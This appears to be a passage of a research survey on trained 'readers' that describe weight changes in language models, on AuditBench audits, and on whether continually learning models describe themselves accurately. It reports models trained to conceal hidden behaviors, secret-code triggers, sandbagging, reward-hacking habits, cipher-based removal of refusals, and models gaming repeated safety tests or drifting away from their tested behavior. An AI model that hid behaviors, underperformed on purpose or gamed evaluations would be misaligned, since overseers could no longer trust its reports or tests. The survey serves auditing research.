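The researchers converted the answers to the right format before scoring them, so format alone can't explain the failure. They attribute it to training sets that were too small and too uniform.

They also trained a reader to report the secret code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 unseen weight changes in each of five models, which is no better than guessing three random digits.

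### What the adapter has access to

The reader doesn't receive the weight difference as an input. If x is the input to a layer, the layer computes

(W + D + A)x = Wx + Dx + Ax

The reader's term, Ax, doesn't depend on D. If W is 2, A is 1 and x is 1, the layer outputs 3.5 when D is 0.5 and 2.5 when D is −0.5, but the reader adds 1 in both cases. Its contribution can differ only in later layers, whose inputs reflect the change.

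This kind of reader therefore learns about a weight change through its effect on activations. If the question doesn't activate some part of the change, the reader gets no information about that part. The secret codes may have been so hard to recover because the part of the change that responds to "432" may do very little until someone types 432. Goel and colleagues also suggest that naming the code is harder than naming the topic. To name the topic, the model only has to trigger a version of the hidden behavior, but to name the code it has to work backwards from the mechanism that detects it. They leave open whether their reader mainly interprets weights or activations.

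A reader of this kind for fast weights would also depend on what the model's queries retrieve. But the reader could change the slow weights that produce those queries, so training might teach it to search the memory more broadly.

### Models trained to deny their behavior

*Introspection Adapters*, published in April 2026, applied the method to a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) and a wider range of behaviors. It also added a second training stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

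The researchers tested the reader on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying behaviors, such as secretly promoting a country's interests, and were trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent had the reader, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. When the researchers simply questioned each model with the reader attached, they got a correct description at least once from 50 of the 56 models.

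The reader sometimes found the effects of a change but not its cause. The researchers fine-tuned nine models to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. The reader's descriptions included the loss of refusals at least once for seven of these models, but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. With the reader, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without the reader, but it never reported the overall aim of getting high scores.

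The reader's main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviors from the reader's training, the reader tends to report one of them anyway, especially when attached to the original, unchanged model. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not. At these rates, if one model in 20 were underperforming deliberately, only about one in ten such reports would be correct.

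Readers can also memorize the particular models they train on. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that a standard reader trained on 520 changed models soon gave nearly perfect answers about them, while its results on AuditBench peaked and then slipped. To address this, the researchers averaged the weights of two changed models and trained the reader to describe both behaviors. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points in the hardest of the benchmark's four groups.

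Averaged changes are slightly more like fast weights, because fast weights usually hold many things at once. But Boëlle and colleagues also found that readers did worse when the test models had been fine-tuned at a different learning rate or for longer. Fast weights would differ from the training examples much more, because a different procedure writes them in a single pass.

### Changes that nobody intended

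All these readers learned from behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters that other people had made for two models, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety testing. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. The reader had to say whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

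They tested the standard reader and a new version that receives Wx and Dx separately, so it can distinguish the effect of the change from the original model's output. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-14B:

| Test | Always guessing the most common answer | Asking the model directly | Simple classifier | Standard reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% | 12.9% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
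| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% | 26.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| New models, new categories | 48.4% | 22.3% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

When both the models and the categories were new, the standard reader did slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer. The new reader did better on Qwen, but on Gemma 3 12B it scored 51.9%, compared with 51.0% for guessing. The classifier, which used the changed model's activations, sometimes beat both readers. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the classification results alone show no clear practical advantage for readers.

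Readers can also describe what changed in writing, which the classifier can't do. On this task, both readers did much better than direct questioning in every test, although scores fell when the categories were new. The task was still easier than finding an unknown side effect, because each question named the category.

### Facts, behaviors and empty changes

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) tested whether a reader could recover individual facts, which is closer to asking what a fast-weight memory stored about Ana. The reader is a full copy of Qwen3-14B that adds a saved weight change to its own weights, describes the change and then removes it.

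The reader's training set contained 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviors, each with its own weight change. It included only facts that the model got wrong before the change and right afterwards, so a failure to describe a fact couldn't mean that the model had never learned it. The questions were general, such as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", and gave no clue about the fact or behavior.

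Controls made up a quarter of each training batch. Half were empty changes and half were random numbers, and the correct output for both was that the reader found nothing new. The loss on both fell quickly, so the reader learned these responses. But low training loss doesn't measure how often the reader would invent a fact for an unfamiliar change.

Chen and colleagues then tested 100 new facts and 100 new behaviors, giving the reader 100 attempts at each. At least one attempt was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviors. This scoring is generous, since a change that the reader described correctly only 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of counting as a success. Someone who didn't already know the answer also couldn't tell which of the 100 attempts was correct.

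A second test suggests that the reader gets some information from the specific weight change, though seldom enough to produce the correct description by itself. The researchers measured the probability the reader assigned to the correct description when given the right weight change, and when given a change for another item of the same type. The loss averaged 0.1255 per token lower with the right change, which would make a 20-token description about 12 times as probable.

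### Readers that take the weights as input

*LoRAcles* also describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. One version, *LoRAcle*, compresses a weight change into a set of vectors and inserts them into a language model's activations, according to its model card. It never runs the changed model, so it could in principle detect a part of the change that no prompt has activated.

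The same weight change can be written in many ways, which makes it harder to read directly. If an adapter's two matrices were single numbers, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 would be the same change with different stored values. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form before reading it. It can then predict an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights, but it doesn't describe them in words.

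General-purpose language models can already interpret very small networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes experiments by Takehi and colleagues in which a model identified which game a small network had learned to play. The model couldn't determine from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users), but it could after inspecting their attention patterns. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a later finding that GPT-6 Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457, whereas even a small released model can have millions of fast weights.

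### Why the scores can't be compared

Much of the gap between a score of 4.76 out of 5 and a success rate of 2% could come from what each test asked for and how the researchers scored it, rather than from differences in the readers' quality.

| Reader | What it had to describe | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | A hidden topic | Average similarity on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4.76 |
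| *Introspection Adapters* | An AuditBench behavior | At least one of an agent's ten guesses is right | 59% |
| Boëlle and colleagues | An AuditBench behavior | Share of 50 answers that are right | About 20% |
| Chen and colleagues | A fact | At least one of 100 answers gives the complete fact | 2% |
| Yoshida and colleagues | A safety change, new models and categories | The right choice out of three | 56.3% on Qwen |

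A topic can be one word, and a similar topic earns partial credit. A fact counts only if the reader gives the subject, the relation, the value and any necessary qualification, so "something about basketball" would fail a test of facts even though it would do well in a test of topics.

Results can differ widely even on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters* reports success on 50 of 56 models (89%), counting a model as a success if at least one answer is correct, but readers for the smaller Qwen3-14B gave correct descriptions in only about 10% of their answers. Accepting loose paraphrases of the target descriptions also raises scores, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5 according to the model card for another weight reader, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*.

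Comparisons within a study are more reliable because they use the same models and scoring. They show that readers usually do better than direct questioning and get worse as the weight changes become less like their training examples.

### A memory with traceable slots

A developer could instead design a memory that is easier to read. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, tested a layer with 262,144 slots, each holding a value. For each query, the layer selects the eight slots whose keys match best and returns a weighted average of their values. To avoid comparing the query with every slot, the layer splits it in half and compares each half with 512 partial keys. Each of the 512 × 512 combinations of partial keys corresponds to one slot.

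The layer reads text in chunks. After each chunk, a gradient step moves the values in the selected slots towards target values derived from the text and leaves the other slots unchanged. A write therefore affects only queries that select the same slots, whereas a write to an ordinary fast-weight matrix can affect any later query that overlaps with the write's key.

These are fast weights, so the results apply to them directly. In a case study, the researchers hid several numbers in a text of about 4,000 tokens and had a small model read it four times. The model then correctly gave 964876 as the number for one label. For each digit, the researchers listed the slots the model had used and the tokens that had most recently written to them. Most of the slots traced back to the correct digit in the text. Others traced back to different hidden numbers or unrelated words, but the model still produced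 the right answer from the combined values.

This lets an observer trace an answer to a place in the text, which a blended matrix doesn't allow. But it is a single successful example, and four readings made success much more likely. After one reading, models of this kind often found fewer than 10% of the hidden numbers. A second reading raised that share to more than 50% in many cases.

The trace also doesn't show a slot's full contents. When several tokens in a chunk write to the same slot, the layer averages their corrections. If one token's target value is 10 and another's is 5, an empty slot that the layer reads without any others ends up holding 7.5, which can't be worked out from either token alone. A write may also move a value only part of the way to its target, leaving some older content behind.

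The case study also doesn't show that these slots caused the answer, because the researchers didn't erase them to see whether the answer changed. The hidden number was about 420 tokens from the end of the text, and the model also had attention layers with a 512-token window, so attention may have helped it find the number.

The words in the trace come from matching slots to the tokens that wrote to them. The model receives only a blend of the stored values, so the trace helps an observer but doesn't help the model report where the number came from.

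The design also includes a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the layer's output comes from memory, which could be more useful for self-reports. When the model processed an article about the company Sakana AI, the gate in an upper layer rose sharply at unfamiliar names such as "David Ha". A model could learn to use this signal to report that it was relying on recent memory, but Zhao and Jones didn't test this.

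Traceable slots can still lose information. When the model read texts from six subjects in turn, its improvement on earlier subjects often disappeared as new material overwrote the old.

### What a reader for fast weights would need

A reader for TTT or Titans memory would need the weight difference, and in some cases the starting weights too. The memory designed by Loo and colleagues stores the difference separately. A Gated DeltaNet matrix that starts at zero is equal to the difference.

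The same information can change a deeper memory's weights by different amounts depending on their starting values, as the earlier example of two small memories showed. A reader can learn to interpret changes from a single starting point if the memory always resets to it. But if an operator keeps the memory between conversations, the starting point differs each time, so the reader would need the starting weights as an input. For Titans, the reader would also need the record of recent surprise, which will continue to change the memory.

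*RoboDemo* (2026), a system for controlling robots, runs the same query through the memory with its current weights and with its starting weights, then subtracts the second result from the first. If the starting matrix were (2, 1) and the current one (12, 1), the query (1, 0) would return 12 now and 2 at the start. The difference, 10, is the part that came from reading. This measures a change in TTT memory, but the system passes the result to a robot controller and doesn't put it into words.

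Training examples would be cheaper to make than for fine-tuning, because each needs only one pass through a text. A developer could invent conversations like Ana's and label each with what she said, who supplied each fact and whether she later corrected it. Training could then work as follows:

1. Run the model on a conversation, save the fast weights, and delete the text and the cache.
2. Load the saved weights and ask a general question, such as "What do you know about the user?"
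3. Train the reader to give the labelled answer. Include empty memories, and memories of texts that don't contain the requested information, for which the correct answer is that it found nothing.
4. Test the reader on new people, facts, wording and text lengths, and count false reports as well as correct ones.

The model should not write the question into the memory it is reading. In a hybrid model, the developer could turn off writing to the fast weights and let attention process the question. A model with only fast weights would need a second memory for the question, because it has no other way to carry words forward.

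Inputs that vary widely in magnitude could also cause problems for the reader. An early version of *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* scored 0% on AuditBench, which its developers attribute to a 32-fold variation in the magnitude of its inputs. A version with consistent scaling reached 48.2%. The magnitude of fast weights may vary with the length of the text, so the developer might have to rescale them too.

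The test should compare the model's answers to the same questions with and without the reader, to show what the reader adds. It should also swap the saved memories of two conversations, to show whether the answers depend on the particular memory. Even a perfect reader couldn't distinguish two conversations that left identical weights.

No published reader appears to describe TTT or Titans memory in words. The nearest precedent is *LoRAcles*, which trained adapters on small sets of documents and then trained a reader to answer questions about those documents, but the adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning. For fast weights, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier that could only choose among four known conditions.

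### Self-knowledge or an instrument for others

Suppose a separate program reads an assistant's saved fast weights and reports to the operator that they contain the fact that Ana lives in Lisbon. The assistant itself receives no new information. *LoRAcle* is an instrument of this kind.

If the operator put the reader's description into the assistant's prompt, the assistant could repeat it accurately, but it would be relying on an outside measurement, like a person with a fever who reads a thermometer.

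An adapter that stays attached to the assistant comes closer to self-knowledge, because the same running network contains the fast weights and produces the report. If replacing the memory with another changed the report to match the new memory, the report would meet the causal definition of introspection, though this alone wouldn't show privileged access.

The information in the reports may come from the adapter rather than the model. Adding the adapter creates a different network, and Goel and colleagues note that the adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe. But some evidence suggests that adapters mostly bring out information the model already has. In *Introspection Adapters*, a minimal adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector to the activations made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent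 as they were without an adapter. Yoshida and colleagues found that the final judgment of "safer" or "riskier" depended more on the outputs of the original weights in late layers than on the combined outputs of the reader and the fine-tuned change.

Even then, not every report from an attached reader would be self-knowledge. The reader in *Introspection Adapters* sometimes reports a behavior from its training set that the model doesn't have, so the report can't have been caused by that behavior. The same adapter can therefore produce an introspective report about one weight change and a fabricated report about another, and the model may state both with equal confidence.

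## Self-knowledge in a model that keeps learning

A model's description of itself can be correct at release and wrong a month later, because new learning can change the model's behavior without updating that description. The problem is limited for fast weights that reset after each sequence, but more serious if the changes accumulate.

### One assistant over a month

Suppose that, at release, Ana's assistant asks for her approval before sending 80% of emails. It has also learned in training to say, "I usually check with you before sending anything." Ana often replies, "Just send it."

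In one version of the assistant, the fast weights return to their release values after each conversation. Late in a long conversation, the assistant may check less often than its self-description implies, but the description is accurate again when the next conversation starts.

If the changes instead persist, and each day's update lowers the rate by one percentage point, the assistant goes from checking 80% of the time to 50% after 30 days. The updates need not change the sentence it learned about itself, so it may still say that it usually checks.

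In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by how long their learning lasts. Some learn only within a session, some write to an external store that outlives the session, and some permanently change their own parameters. Fast weights that reset belong in the first group, and Ana's second assistant belongs in the third. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that stored memories are already widely used, while lasting weight changes after release are still a research topic. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) likewise write that the field mostly treats continual learning as context management.

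When asked about its own behavior, the assistant could repeat a description it has learned, which may be out of date. It could also process the situation with its current weights and report what it would do, so its answer would change as the weights change.

### Predicting behavior after it changes

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model's self-predictions keep up with changes in its behavior. They first trained models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict "u" as the second character of its answer. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

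The researchers also trained models to predict each other's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behavior, predicted them with only 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy, well below GPT-4o's 49.4% for its own.

They then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training changed GPT-4o's behavior but contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

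So the predictions partly followed the change without retraining, but at least 43% of them matched neither the old behavior nor the new.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then works out the property from it. This would explain why the predictions changed. The question includes the prompt, so the updated weights process that prompt just as they would if the model were answering it. The model would not need a stored description of itself or a way to inspect what the fine-tuning changed.

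Simulation would also explain the failures. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Reviews and stories are probably too long to simulate before writing them. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint or objection would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

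*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data or built-in biases. This objection applies less to the fine-tuning experiment, which compares one model's predictions with its own behavior before and after the fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could still have shifted the answers and the predictions in the same direction. For example, a general bias towards risk would change both how a model gambles and how it describes itself.

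These results suggest that Ana could ask the assistant what it would do with a particular email. "How often do you check with me?" is harder to answer because it covers many situations.

### Training that moves its own target

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models, then tested whether it also improved what the models said about their general tendencies. The training had almost no effect on those statements.

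| Model | Accuracy in predicting single answers, before and after | Correlation between self-reports and behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

The low correlations fit their wider finding that models' self-descriptions mostly reflect how AI assistants behave in general.

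The researchers also directly trained models to predict their own rates of answering "yes". Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. On 40 new categories of question, the correlation between each model's predicted and actual bias towards "yes" rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek.

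A model can therefore learn a narrow fact about its own tendencies, but the training also changed those tendencies. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behavior better than its new behavior (correlations of 0.949 and 0.851). Gemma's behavior changed less, and its predictions matched its old and new behavior about equally well (0.942 and 0.949).

Blandfort and Pawar name Llama as the clearest case of an outdated description, but in the figures they report, Llama's description correlates more strongly with its new behavior (0.934) than with its old behavior (0.736). The Qwen result is therefore safer evidence that a model's description can be outdated.

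Training a model to describe its own behavior can change that behavior, so making the description accurate is a fixed-point problem. Suppose a developer measures that Ana's assistant checks 50% of the time and trains it to say so. If that training lowers the rate to 45%, the new description is five points too high. A second round that teaches "45%" might lower the rate to 43%. The description approaches the actual rate only if each round changes the behavior less than the one before. If the assistant also keeps learning from Ana, the two may never match.

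Some apparent gains in self-knowledge arose because training made the models' behavior more typical. On a test of demographic bias in decisions, self-reports improved for all four models trained on their own rates. For three of them, however, the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of their behavior. After subtracting this effect, Blandfort and Pawar found model-specific gains in correlation of 0.07 to 0.29. They found no consistent gain on their tests of capability or of giving in to pushback.

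Both *Looking Inward* and this follow-up used ordinary fine-tuning, so their results apply to fast weights only by analogy.

### Whether test-time updates leave lasting memories

A model's self-description goes out of date only if updates have lasting effects. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Perplexity* that most results on test-time training provide little evidence about whether they do. A typical experiment updates a model on one part of a text and finds that it predicts the next part better. Others may then cite the result as evidence that an assistant could remember a user's preference next week. Song and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and judged that the evidence for TTT layers, In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E supports only adaptation to the current text or task. Many of the papers they discuss claim only this kind of adaptation.

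In another experiment, they took one gradient step on a sentence containing an invented access code, using a small adapter in each of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, in different words and after a delay.

The updates lowered the loss on the correct answer by about 0.5 to 0.7, but none of the models produced a correct code in 48 questions each. A drop of 0.7 in the loss only doubles the probability of the correct answer, so if the correct code went from 1% to 2%, the model would still output something else.

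A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9% for direct and delayed questions and to 54.2% for reworded ones. But the model's locality score, which measures how well an update leaves unrelated behavior intact, fell from 97.9% to 9.7%.

The model with one-step updates also had trouble with corrections. When a later sentence replaced an old code with a new one, it never gave either code in 72 tests. With a text memory that overwrote the old entry, the model gave only the new code in 68 tests and both codes in the other four.

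However, text memory did not always work. In an easy test, a keyword search found the right sentence and the model answered all 48 questions correctly. When the store also contained misleading sentences, the search did not rank the right one first in any of 48 attempts. It also failed in all 24 attempts when the store held both an old and a corrected version.

These results come from adapter updates to models that were not trained to learn this way, so they apply to TTT layers or Titans only by analogy. Still, the evidence that repeated training can change a model's general tendencies is much stronger than the evidence that one update can store a usable fact. After a month of weight updates, Ana's assistant could plausibly check with her less often and still be unable to recall that she told it to "just send it".

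### Honesty about a changing state

If the assistant says it usually checks but no longer does, Ana is misled even though the assistant is hiding nothing. A more honest answer would include the evidence for the claim: "In tests at release, I checked 80% of the time, but I have had updates since then." To say this reliably, the assistant needs the date and result of the test, which someone could supply in its prompt. Its current weights may not contain a record of how they changed, as the earlier examples of identical matrices showed.

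An outdated self-description could also make an assistant sound safer than it is, if the assistant has gradually become less cautious. The favorable bias that Blandfort and Pawar found in models' predictions about themselves would have the same effect.

Some changes are hard to ask about because nobody expects them. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. An operator checking for side effects would be unlikely to ask about goblins, so the model would have to notice the change without being prompted.

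A model's values could change in the same way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post, argues that developers choose their training examples carefully but would have much less control over what a model learns after deployment. A model could also resolve conflicts between its goals on its own, for example by deciding that helpfulness always comes before caution. A person could find that conclusion if the model saved it in a text file, but if it changed only the weights, the model might still recite the principles it had at release. These are forecasts, and the post reports no measurements of such changes.

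### Evaluations that expire

Safety tests before release assume that users will get the model that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it, and its safety report no longer describes the version in use.

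Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the same concern and add that a malicious user could deliberately feed a model harmful training data. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points to research in which fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training.

Chan notes that current methods cost too much to retest a model after every update. If each user's copy learns separately, there is also no single model to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies through long simulated histories before release to see what they might become, then using monitors after release to forecast how each copy will change. They acknowledge that such forecasts may face fundamental obstacles.

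Fast weights that reset after each conversation avoid most of this, because every conversation starts from the tested version. But a test that uses only short prompts would miss any change in behavior that builds up over 100,000 tokens. Testers would need to include long conversations and check the model's behavior near the end.

### The case for memory that people can read

The forum post distinguishes bounded, legible updates from unbounded, opaque ones. An update is bounded if it cannot take the model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and legible if people can read what the model learned. The simplest way to make learning legible is to store it in text files, where a user can delete an unwanted line. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

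Programs can check text updates too. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a method that scores edits to an AI agent's skill files (written instructions for particular tasks) by how much each edit would change a trait of the agent. So far, the researchers have validated it for one trait, a tendency to seek out data, starting from 63 public skill files.

Readable memory could also improve self-reports. According to the forum post, a model with a detailed record of its past actions could explain decisions that are no longer in its prompt, provided it is honest.

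However, reading a memory does not show how strongly it affects behavior. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The model began with a written self-description that emphasized caution. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasized quick decisions, let the model save memories from conversations with users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description. Another model scored the answers for decisiveness:

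| Self-description | Saved memories | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 |
| Cautious again | Yes | 5.4 |

Changing the self-description raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 points (68%) of that increase remained after Tallam restored the original description. The model still behaved decisively while working from a description of itself as cautious. An outdated self-description can therefore mislead people even when all the learning is in text. The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, so the exact percentage means little. Storing the learning as text still had an advantage, because deleting the saved memories as well would have recreated the original set-up exactly.

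Text files are also very easy to copy. If a few files hold everything an agent has learned, someone could reproduce its personality and habits by giving them to another copy of the model. The forum post warns that an agent could do this itself, without stealing any weights. Weight changes are harder to move because they work only with the network that produced them. The post still rates opaque memories that many agents share as the greater danger, because people could not see what was spreading.

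### What each remedy restores

Developers can combine several remedies. The remedies differ in which of the five kinds of access (influence, cued recall, listing, source and change) they give the model or its operator.

| Remedy | Access it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Update log | Listing, source and change, for whatever the log records | How an update affected behavior |
| Saved checkpoints | Change, by comparing versions | Where the change came from, and any difference nobody tests for |
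| Bounded updates | None, though they limit how outdated a description can get | Everything that changes within the limit |
| Regular self-tests | Influence, for the behaviors tested, and change if the tests repeat | Source, and all other behaviors |

**Update logs.** With text memory, the log can be the dated history of the files. With weight updates, the log can record that the assistant trained on Ana's "Just send it" on March 3, but not what the training did. If the assistant can read the log, it can correctly report when it received an instruction and from whom. That report comes from a document, and anyone else with the log could make it.

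An operator who saves a checkpoint of the old weights can ask the old and new versions of the model the same questions, or give the weight difference to a trained reader. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of the earlier model to generate practice examples that help the updated model keep its old abilities. It measures "retention", the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the new one gets 76 of those right plus eight others. The total rises to 84, but retention is 95% because the new version misses four questions that the old one got right.

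Daily copies are practical for resettable memories that an operator decides to keep. For the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model, 30 daily copies of the fast weights would take up about 5.3 gigabytes per user.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated, with new tests if they drift too far. The rate of checking in Ana's assistant falls by one point a day, so an alarm that sounds when the rate falls by more than five points in a day would never sound. An alarm with the same threshold that compares each day with the release version would sound on the sixth day. Limiting the size of the weight change is not enough, because fine-tuning a single rank-one adapter in one layer can make a model consistently choose risky options.

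An operator could give the assistant 100 test emails every week and count how often it checks. If the true rate were near 50%, the result would typically be off by about five percentage points, so the test would easily detect a 30-point fall over a month but not a one-point fall in a day. Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both warn that a model that keeps learning may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. The operator can avoid this by testing a copy with its updates switched off.

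The results would help other observers at least as much as they would help the assistant. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own measured behavior, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behavior in other situations rose from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model given the same records predicted that behavior with a correlation of 0.28.

With a log and recent test results in its prompt, the assistant could tell Ana, "I now check about half the time, down from 80% at release." It could add that she had told it to send emails without asking, but it would not know whether that caused the change. The operator could find out by restarting from the release checkpoint, repeating the month's updates without those instructions, and seeing whether the rate still falls.
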